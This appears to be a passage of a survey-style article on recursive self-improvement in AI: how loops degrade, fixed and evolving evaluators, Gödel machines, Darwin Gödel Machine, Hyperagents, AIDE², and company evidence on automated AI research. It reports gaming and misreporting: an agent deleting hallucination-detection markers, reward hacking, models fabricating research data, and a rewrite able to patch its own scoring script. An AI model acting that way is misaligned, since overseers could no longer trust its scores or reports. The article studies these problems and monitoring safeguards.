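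Adding real data would reverse the collapse, so it isn't inevitable. Chen and colleagues conclude that loops degrade without outside information, but that nobody has to run them that way. It is still unknown how little outside information is enough to prevent the degradation.

Loops can also lose diversity in the tasks they practise on. When one copy of a model generates problems and another solves them, the first may end up producing only a narrow range of problems that reliably earn it a reward. The solver then keeps improving at those problems but no longer gets new kinds to practise on. Its score can still look excellent as long as the test problems come from the same range.

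The fourth failure is the hardest to detect because the criterion has become wrong. Suppose the government changes the sales tax rate on 1 January, but the shop's tests still contain the old rate. The agent still passes all 20 tests and its repairs are varied and genuine, but every customer pays the wrong tax. An agent that charged the correct tax would fail. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in". They point out that the other three failures show up in quantities the loop already measures, but recognising this one requires a view from outside the loop.

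A-Evolve-Training partly detected such a problem. During its run, its internal test scores kept reaching new records while its results on an external measure stayed flat, and the system began to treat a record internal score as evidence against a candidate. Chen and colleagues consider this an important sign that a loop can detect a corrupted signal. However, the system had an external score to compare with the internal one, and it never had to judge whether the external measure was worth pursuing. The shop's agent has only the 20 tests, so it can't make such a comparison.

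### Whether a fixed evaluator is safe

The great advantage of a fixed evaluator is that scores from different months are comparable. If the agent passed 14 tests in January and 19 in June, and nobody changed the tests, it has become better at passing those tests. An outsider can also repeat the measurement.

It also gives the system a fixed target to exploit. Chen and colleagues cite research by Gao and colleagues on models trained to score well with a learned judge. The judge's score keeps rising, but the true quality of the answers peaks and then falls. The judge hasn't changed, but the system has found more answers that score well without being good.

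Tests that reward finishing a task can have a similar effect. In a benchmark called SciIntegrity-Bench, the only honest response was to admit that the research task could not be done. Seven leading models failed in 34.2% of cases. When data were missing, all seven made some up, and they differed only in whether they said so. Without explicit pressure to finish, the models hid this less often but still made up data.

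Bounded self-improvement can therefore be unsafe despite its name. The bound fixes the system's goal but doesn't limit how capable the system becomes or what it does to get a high score. A proof checker is the best case because nothing false can pass it, but most of what companies want from AI systems can't be checked that way. Somebody has to update tests and learned judges as the system finds their weaknesses.

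### Evaluators that change with the agents

Some researchers have begun to automate those updates. Chen and colleagues count at least five separate projects in 2026 that improve the evaluator alongside the system. One of the most developed is *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

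The system keeps a collection of programs, each of which contains agents that do a task, evaluators that score their work, and an agent that edits all of this code. It divides the search into periods and keeps one evaluator frozen during each, so all agents face the same standard. Meanwhile, it creates candidate evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, a candidate replaces the old evaluator only if it did better on those examples. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from a lenient reviewer can't be compared with scores from a strict one.

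Iacob and colleagues also limit how much harm a mistaken replacement can do. Let Q be an evaluator's true score on the fixed examples, and suppose every measured score is within η of the true one. Choosing the challenger with the highest measured score then guarantees that

Q(e_new) ≥ Q(e_old) − 2η

If the measurements are accurate to within two percentage points, for instance, the new evaluator can be at most four points worse than the old one. But this guarantee covers only the fixed examples, so an evaluator could improve on those while getting worse at everything else.

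In programming, where ordinary tests were also available, an evolving code reviewer helped. The resulting agent passed 82.1% of tasks it had not seen during the search, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with fixed evaluators. In mathematical proof, the ranking depended on which graders were included. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for Huang and Yang's hand-built loop, but one of the three graders was the system's own. Without that grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. Huang and Yang's loop also wrote more proofs that earned full marks (55.0% against 48.3%).

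The experiment with scientific papers shows how a changing evaluator can introduce a new assumption. The reviewer from the ordinary search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, the researchers collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The selected reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of AI-written ones. It agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, less often than the more lenient reviewer.

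Iacob and colleagues describe the new reviewer as equally strict with human-written and AI-written papers. But equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two sets of papers are equally good, and no human reviewer read the AI-written ones to check. Some may have deserved acceptance, in which case the training taught the reviewer to reject good work. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by AI writers guided by these reviewers, up from 21.8%. All four accepted more papers, so the writers had not just learned to satisfy one of them. The papers may have improved, or the writers may have learned what AI reviewers in general tend to accept.

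This system's evaluators change, but it is not fully open-ended in Chen and colleagues' sense. It cannot change the fixed examples or the code that runs the scoring, so it is still bounded one level above the evaluators. The rule about rejecting accepted papers weakens that bound, because part of the standard now comes from what earlier evaluators did.

### Auditing a changing evaluator

An auditor can check a changing evaluator if someone has kept the old versions of the tests and the agent. Suppose the shop lets its agent improve the tests as well as the repairs, and the score rises from 18 to 20 out of 20. The auditor runs the old tests on the new agent. If the new agent passes all 20, the repairs have improved. If it still passes only 18, the auditor runs the new tests on the old agent. If the old agent passes all 20, the whole gain came from the tests. The new tests may be easier, or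 the agent may have corrected two tests that were wrong, so a person still has to read what changed.

Besides its log of changes, the shop would have to save every version of the agent and the tests, and keep the old tests and any fixed examples where the agent cannot edit them. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that whatever influences an agent can also reach any control inside its running program, so controls have to be outside it. The evaluator has to be outside too, because an agent that can write to the folder containing the tests can change what counts as success.

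Frequent changes make the comparison less useful. After one replacement, the old and new tests probably measure much the same thing. After 50, the first version may be so out of date that failing it means nothing, and the auditor has to rely on the fixed examples. By then those examples are also a target, because they have been used to choose every evaluator. The auditor needs another set of examples that wasn't used to choose evaluators, and has to replace it when it goes out of date. At the shop, someone has to read the new tax law and put the new rate into that set by hand.

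## When self-improvement is recursive

Self-improvement is recursive only if the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, also gets better, so that one gain helps produce the next. An agent can keep scoring higher without getting better at improving itself, whether its evaluator stays fixed or changes. Suppose the shop's coding agent rewrites its own instructions every Friday, and each new version fixes a few more bugs than the last. If it finds new instructions in December by the same method it used in January, it has improved about fifty times without improving that method.

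*ReSI* (2026), which describes a loop for making models safer, credits Yampolskiy with a similar three-way distinction. A system may merely modify itself, improve itself within a fixed algorithm, or improve itself recursively, with each new version better than the last at optimising later versions.

A fair comparison of two improvers gives them the same agent to work on and the same budget. Let G(I, A, b) be the gain that improver I achieves when it starts from agent A with budget b. If I₀ helped to produce I₁, the step between them is recursive when

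G(I₁, A, b) > G(I₀, A, b)

Suppose January's improver can add 6 points to the score of January's agent in 20 attempts. If December's improver adds 9 points to the same January agent in 20 attempts, the improver has got better. If it also adds 6, the system has only repeated the same process many times, even if December's agent is far better at fixing bugs. Both improvers should start from the same agent because one that already fixes 90% of bugs has less room to improve than one that fixes 50%.

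This definition combines the requirements of two papers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, requires later gains to be larger from shared starting points, with matched budgets and independent tests. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) compares each successor with the version that produced it, and also accepts a comparable gain achieved with less work. It requires the old version to have helped cause the new one, and it reserves "recursive improvement" for gains that continue over several generations.

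### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite every part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites. At the start, the program p contains one routine that deals with the outside world and another that searches for proofs. The search begins from axioms, which are statements that the program takes as given. They describe the hardware, the rewards, what the program knows about its environment, and the program's own initial code. The program tries to maximise

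u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r is the reward at each step, t is the present, T is the end of the machine's lifetime, s is the machine's state and Env is the state of the environment. E is the expected value, so u is the expected total reward from t to T.

The proof searcher writes a candidate rewrite and looks for a proof that, in simplified notation,

u(make the rewrite now) > u(leave p as it is)

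When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite. The option of leaving p as it is includes everything the unchanged searcher might discover later, so the proof shows that making this rewrite is also better than waiting for another one. The proof also covers the rewrite's effect on later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a second improver to improve the first, or a third to improve the second.

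Some of these proofs could be short, because the machine only has to prove which option brings more reward, without calculating either amount. For example, a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher takes a moment and saves time for as long as the machine runs. The machine can also replace its own utility function, but only with one that is provably better by the old one. That would answer Salib's worry that an improved version might have different goals, though only for goals that somebody can write down as a formula.

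A change that increases a system's reward can make it worse at improving itself. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. The machine might then delete most of its code, including the proof searcher, and never improve again.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and the proofs are the main obstacle. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. A Gödel machine must therefore reject some useful rewrites because it can't prove they help, however long it searches. A real one must also reject those whose proofs need more time or memory than it has. A bigger practical difficulty is that the axioms have to describe the world well enough to support the proof. To prove that adding "look for duplicate functions before editing"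 raises the shop agent's expected reward, the machine would need axioms about the bugs that customers will report, and a proof of how a model with billions of weights will respond to that sentence.

Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. But engineers accept changes without proof every day, because they can try them. Schmidhuber took this approach himself in the 1990s. According to Ren and colleagues, his "success-story algorithm" let a system modify itself, then undid modifications to enforce a long-term acceleration in reward.

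### From proof to testing

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023, applied testing to the improver itself. Its "seed improver" was a short program that took a piece of code and a scoring function, asked a language model for better versions, and returned the one with the highest score. An improver's own score, the meta-utility, was the average score of the programs it produced:

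û(I) = average of u(I(u, s)) over a set of tasks

For each task, s is the starting program and u its scoring function. Zelikman and colleagues then gave the improver its own code to improve, with û as the scoring function, and left the language model's weights unchanged. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) reports that the improver discovered several strategies, including genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end. The rewritten improvers did better on average with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

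STOP scored improvers by what they produced. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, scored the agents by how well they programmed, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at rewriting its own code. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps for 80 rounds:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
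2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves a more precise editing tool and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only the highest-scoring agent so far would not have found that agent.

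The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing. This version improved early on, but its gains quickly tapered off. Since the two versions differed only in which agent did the editing, this suggests that the later agents in the full system had become better at improving agents. But the evidence is indirect, because the experiment never tested an early and a late agent on improving the same agent.

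In a side experiment on hallucination, where a model reports things that never happened, one of the system's agents raised its score by removing the markers that the check used to detect hallucinations. If a loop selects by score alone, later versions can inherit such tricks along with the real improvements.

### Good agents with poor descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that agents that score higher on programming tests are not reliably better starting points for further improvement. Suppose agent A solves 40% of the tasks and its three children solve 38%, 40% and 41%. Agent B solves only 35%, but its children solve 44%, 45% and 47%. A search that favours high scores would concentrate on A, although B produces better children.

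Wang and colleagues therefore score an agent by combining the test results of its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports their theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this score could do what a Gödel machine does. In practice, a system has to estimate the score from the descendants an agent already has, and a promising agent may have only two.

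Another limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine was that the agent could not edit the human-written routine that used test results to decide what the agent should change. The system also assumed that an agent that gets better at its task gets better at rewriting its own code. This would not hold outside programming, since getting better at poetry doesn't make an agent better at rewriting code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put the agent that does the task and the agent that proposes changes into one program, and let the second agent edit both, including its own routine for proposing changes.

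They also measured the improver separately from the agent. To calculate their measure, imp@50, they freeze the improver, give it 50 rounds to improve a given agent, and record how much higher the best new agent scores on a test than the starting agent. This is close to G(I, A, b), except that the budget is set in rounds instead of money. They first let the system improve at predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and at designing rewards for training simulated robots. Then they moved the results to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

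| What they moved to the new task | Median gain in 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| Only the agent that does the task | 0.100 |
| Only the improver | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the improver. The rewritten improvers tracked the scores of earlier versions and kept notes on what had gone wrong. According to one note, a change meant to make the paper reviewer less harsh had gone too far, and the reviewer now accepted 94% of papers. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which people had adapted by hand for the first two tasks, gained nothing on the new task.

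The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 0.620 gain came from learning the format. But the original improver usually failed to fix even the format in 50 rounds, so the rewritten improvers were clearly better at this task.

There is much less evidence of a second step, in which the better improver improves itself further. When the transferred improvers kept rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the best agents reached 0.640, barely above the 0.630 that frozen improvers had reached in 50 rounds. A system that started from scratch reached 0.610 after 200 rounds, and the difference from 0.640 was not statistically significant. The transferred improvers' large initial advantage had almost disappeared by the end. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. They kept the language model, the method of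 choosing parents and the evaluation fixed in the main experiments, partly for safety.

### AIDE²

The most thorough test so far of a loop that improves AI research agents comes from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a task, such as training a model to make accurate predictions. In the outer loop, another agent improves the research agent's code.

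The inner loop works as follows. On task t, agent a proposes its i-th solution from its earlier solutions x_{<i} and their public scores r_pub:

x_i = a(x_{<i}, r_pub(x_{<i}))

It continues until it has spent a fixed sum of money and then submits one solution, x̂_t. The system tests that solution on private data, which gives the score r_priv, and averages the private scores over all T tasks to grade the agent:

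g(a) = (1/T) Σ_t r_priv(x̂_t)

The outer loop repeats the same process one level up. The outer agent a_out reads the earlier research agents and their grades, and writes a new one:

a_k = a_out(a_{<k}, g(a_{<k}))

The system then keeps the agent with the highest grade so far:

a*_k = argmax g(a), over all agents a up to step k

The research agent never sees the private scores, so it cannot directly optimise the number that determines whether it is kept. This precaution mattered because about a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² graded and rejected had beaten the current best agent on public scores but fell short on private ones. Every agent also had the same budget for each task, so none could win by using more resources.

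The tasks covered machine learning, competition-style programming problems, and the design of scaffolds for other agents. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the research agents on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. In 8 days without human intervention, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and AIDE² accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own research agent, the product of two years of human work. In two further complete runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

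The best of a hundred noisy grades is probably high partly by luck, so results on tests not used for the selection are more informative. Srikanth and colleagues used four such tests. The table gives the average for each with its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance.

| Test | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
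| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| Machine-learning research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four tests. It was clearly ahead of the human-built agent in programming contests, but the differences on the two machine-learning tests were small enough to be due to chance. On weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks, the final agent found nearly the same good solution in all three runs, while each of the other two agents found a comparable one at most once.

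The starting agent always built on its best solution so far. The final agent switches among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or a complete rewrite, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also reads a short summary of its past attempts instead of the full record. On two of the tests, the summary made its prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run, so it could make more attempts.

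Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking on a kind of task not used for selection. The agents wrote small programs for graphics chips and were scored on how fast each program ran in isolation. The researchers then used the programs to train real models, and counted a case as reward hacking if the program crashed or kept less than half of its apparent speed-up. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, or from about 21 of the 38 cases to 12. The human-built agent's rate was 39%, only about three cases more than the final agent's. The fall is encouraging because nobody had selected for it, but the researchers could not tell which rewrites had caused it.

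One of the accepted changes shows how hard it is to keep an agent from influencing its evaluator. A scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The repair was sensible, but it means that a rewrite could affect how the system scored the agent, and another patch might have used the same access to inflate the score.

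### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues call this process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. But the human-built agent did all the editing in the 8-day run. Under the stricter definition, the run shows a fixed improver improving a research agent seven times. Those gains do not establish whether the new agents would be better improvers.

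Their "ignition test" addresses that question by putting a discovered agent in charge of the outer loop. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps of the main run and gave copies of it to two improvers. One was the human-built agent, which had produced it, and the other was the discovered agent itself. Each improver had three runs of 50 steps.

The discovered agent's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780 and the human-built agent's at 0.782. The discovered agent approached its final level after roughly 20 steps and the human-built agent after roughly 40, so the discovered agent may improve agents faster. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each agent had three runs and the differences between runs were large. They say only that the discovered agent was not obviously worse at improving agents.

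This experiment is the most relevant to the definition because only the improver differed, while the agent being improved and the number of steps stayed the same. A clear win for the discovered agent would therefore have meant G(I₁, A, b) > G(I₀, A, b). A higher grade for the research agent cannot show this inequality.

The test would need roughly 32 runs, 16 of each improver, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 between their final grades. This assumes that the final grades of identical runs typically differ from their average by 0.01 (the standard deviation). At the speed of the main run, 50 steps take about four days, so doing all 32 runs one after another would take over four months, though many could run at once. Grades that level off would also hide a difference. The main run ended at 0.778, close to both averages in the ignition test, so the selection tasks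 may leave little room for higher grades.

### Gains that fade, hold steady or grow

Even a clear win in the ignition test would not mean that improvement was accelerating. Suppose the shop's agent repairs 100 bugs a day, the first round of self-improvement adds 10, and each later round adds k times as many as the one before. If g is the first gain, the total gain after n rounds is

g + gk + gk² + … + gkⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k)

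or simply ng when k is 1.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Total after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 20 |
| k = 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| k = 1.2 | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 20.7 | 51.6 | 260 |

When k is 0.5, the shop can repeat the process forever without gaining more than 20 repairs a day. When k is 1, the agent improves steadily and repairs 200 bugs a day after ten rounds. Improvement accelerates only when k is above 1, and the agent then repairs about 360 bugs a day after ten rounds.

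The value of k does not by itself reveal whether the improver is getting better, because useful changes also become harder to find. Let a be the ratio between what the new improver and the old one can achieve from the same starting point, and let h be the share of opportunity that remains after each round. As a simple approximation,

k = a × h

Suppose h is 0.5, so that each round's improvements are twice as hard to find as the last round's. A fixed improver has a = 1, so k = 0.5. If the improver becomes twice as good every round, k is 1 and the gains stay level. To reach k = 1.2, it would have to become 2.4 times as good every round. An improver that becomes 1.5 times as good every round is recursive, but its gains fade because k is 0.75.

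*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies a related model to whole AI research programmes. In that model, whether feedback grows or fades depends on how strongly better AI raises research productivity and how quickly further progress becomes harder. The delay before a gain helps with further research affects how fast the feedback appears. Delay also affects the pace of improvement in the shop. If each round adds 1.2 times as many repairs as the last but takes 1.5 times as long, the gain per day falls by a fifth every round.

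### What a study has to show

Another survey with the title *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), who include Qingsong Wen, sets out criteria for judging such claims. It asks whether the system gained on its tasks, whether it kept its earlier abilities, and whether its way of producing updates improved. It then examines how strong the evidence is: whether the tests were independent, whether the researchers controlled for resources, whether the gains carried over to new settings, and whether the study covered several rounds. Applied to the three most relevant systems, the criteria give roughly this picture:

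| Criterion | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains on independent tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier abilities kept | Little evidence | Little evidence | Little evidence, though reward hacking fell |
| Better improver | Indirect evidence | Yes, for one step | Inconclusive |
| Equal resources for the improvers | Same number of rounds | Same number of rounds | Same number of steps |
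| Gains in new settings | Yes, for the agents | Yes, for the improver | Yes, for the agents |
| Improver better over several rounds | No separate measurement | No clear effect | No |

Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later changes, but that nobody has yet shown that self-improvement can reliably accelerate.

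The second criterion is easy to neglect. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites studies in which early gains later reversed, and one in which a system's intact behaviour hid a loss of knowledge. In the experiments on memory and workflows, coding agents improved but refused far fewer requests for malware, which suggests that safety should be among the abilities checked.

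The criterion about the improver requires the most careful design. The same survey describes MASS, a system that uses its updated model to do the tasks, to optimise and to evaluate. If its results improve over two cycles, the gain could come from any of the three roles. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates the question of whether an improver now produces better ways of learning from the question of whether the improved improver can also improve itself. It suggests a control in which researchers keep the improver but withhold the knowledge it has acquired. At the shop, they would run December's improver without its notes. If the advantage disappears, it came from the notes, which a person could read or delete.

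A convincing study of recursive self-improvement would save a copy of the improver from every generation. It would give each copy the same starting agent, the same budget and fresh tasks, and repeat the comparison enough times to distinguish real differences from chance. If the successive copies raised the agent's score by 6, 7 and then 9 points, the improver would be getting better with each generation. Gains of 6, 9 and 9 would mean it improved once and then stopped, which is roughly what *Hyperagents* found.

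### Early signs of acceleration

For safety, the urgent question is whether people could tell early enough that a loop was accelerating. The score is a poor guide. After two rounds, the shop's agent repairs 115 bugs a day if k is 0.5, 120 if k is 1 and 122 if k is 1.2. If each measured gain is uncertain by about 3 repairs, the last two cases look the same. The difference becomes clear around the fourth round, when the gain is 10 repairs if k is 1 and 17 if k is 1.2. People have about a month to notice if each round takes 8 days, but only an afternoon if each takes an hour.

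How often a loop finds an improvement is also an ambiguous sign of whether its improver is getting better. In the main AIDE² run, five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first 47 steps and only two in the remaining 52. The improver was fixed, so improvements were probably getting harder to find. In a loop where the improver also changed, the same slowdown could happen even while the improver got better, if the improvements became harder to find faster than the improver's ability grew.

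That case is more dangerous. Suppose the improver becomes 1.8 times as good each round (a = 1.8) and h is 0.5, so k = a × h = 0.9 and the gains are shrinking. Someone watching only the score would conclude that the loop was stalling. But if the company then gave the agent new tools that opened up more possible improvements and raised h to 0.6, k would rise to 1.08 and the gains would start to grow. The best early sign is therefore a, measured by testing each new improver against the previous one from the same starting point. If a stays near 1, the loop is only repeating itself, but if it stays well above 1, the gains could grow later even if the score is flat now.

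How much the loop does without people is a weaker sign of recursion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that a highly autonomous process may contribute little to the next system if its results fail evaluation or nobody can safely use them. An improver may also appear to accelerate because it has become better at exploiting the tests. The comparison therefore needs tasks the loop has never used for selection, just as AIDE² needed private scores to reject rewrites that only looked good.

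Such tests are expensive, but a developer could run a cheaper version by counting how many steps each improver needs to reach a set grade. The possible difference between 20 and 40 steps in the ignition test is an example. An automatic halt like Yudkowsky's "controlled ascent" needs a measure like this to trigger it. For example, a company might pause the loop for review if two successive improvers each did at least 20% better than their predecessors. The test and the halt switch would have to stay outside the loop's control. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar for the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a part that the system cannot modify could evaluate and halt the rest.

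## AI systems that build their successors

AIDE² improved the code around a model but did not change the model itself. By recursive self-improvement, AI companies usually mean an AI system that makes the next model. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic said this had not happened and was not inevitable, but might happen before most institutions were ready.

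OpenAI describes two stages on the way to what it calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company expects to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, this second system could set its own research questions and would need less supervision. OpenAI still describes it as working under human supervision, so neither stage is fully autonomous. The company considers full RSI further off and admits that it doesn't yet know how to get there safely.

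Definitions of recursive self-improvement vary even within one company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" and called it the main driver of recent advances. Recursive self-improvement is well under way by that definition, though it has not begun by Anthropic's definition from June.

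Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), of the AI testing nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), found three uses of the term "recursive self-improvement" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Some people apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Others require feedback strong enough to make the percentage rate of growth rise. A third group, including Anthropic, requires full autonomy. Whitfill and Cunningham decided not to use the term in a technical sense.

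### What full autonomy leaves out and adds

Under Anthropic's definition, the system doing the improving doesn't have to change. Claude could design and train a new model while its own weights and scaffold stayed the same. The successor doesn't have to be better at building models either. If it were better at law and medicine but no better at AI research, Claude would still have built its successor autonomously, although the improver would have stopped getting better after one step. Conversely, the shop's coding agent wouldn't count even if it rewrote its own scaffold every Friday without human review and got better at rewriting it, because it trains no new model.

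The definition also requires full autonomy, but it is hard to say how much autonomy counts as full. People still have to buy the chips and probably have to ask for a new model, just as they set the objective for A-Evolve-Training. In Anthropic's description of a fully autonomous future, people still oversee the work and check the results. A company could therefore reach this stage without running a closed loop, if its staff reviewed each successor before using it.

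A definition that requires full autonomy also excludes an AI system that does 99% of the work while a person picks the projects, however fast the work goes. Evidence about partial automation is therefore more informative than knowing whether a company has met the definition.

### Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic divides model development into engineering, such as writing code and running the training, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting them. Its evidence is strongest for engineering. Claude now writes over 80% of the code the company merges, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

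The eightfold figure measures the amount of code, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench. Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though some disagree.

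*Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) estimates how much more productive researchers are if they produce eight times as much code. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half on other work, and the amount of code has to stay in proportion to the other work. Even instant coding would free only half the day, so the researcher could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that researchers now write much more code for each hour of other work. Kwa concludes that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. One reader objected that writing code faster lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

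Anthropic runs the same small research exercise on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The comparison between models is fair because the task and the checks are fixed. But the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains, so this result doesn't mean Anthropic has made its real training 52 times as fast.

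In another project, agents running on Claude had to design the experiments themselves. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the performance of the strong model when researchers train it on correct answers. The measure is

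share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a result of 70% would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

The result is striking, even though the agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Agents that work towards one score can easily find a method that works on the models in the test and little else, which may have happened here.

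Anthropic says that choosing what to do next is the part of research people still do better than models. To measure this, the company collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

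Those moments favour the models, because Anthropic picked ones where the researcher had chosen poorly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. If ordinary work contained equal numbers of both, Mythos Preview's suggestion would be better about 42% of the time. A model in charge of its own research would have to detect its own unproductive directions without a person's choice for comparison.

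In September Anthropic reported a broader figure: Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development (Associated Press, *What is recursive self-improvement?*, 2026). "Leading" here means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people still supervising.

OpenAI's best-known figure is that, by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every working day of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so five agents that spend eight hours on the same bug without fixing it add five agent-workdays. The figure measures running time, but Kahn reported it as more than three days of research output.

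OpenAI's other figures are more informative about autonomy. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents.

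### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The companies reported all of these figures themselves. In November 2026, METR published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied benchmark scores, training records, staffing and computing power, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

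The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and included models that the company had never released. The estimates varied with the method:

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
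| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
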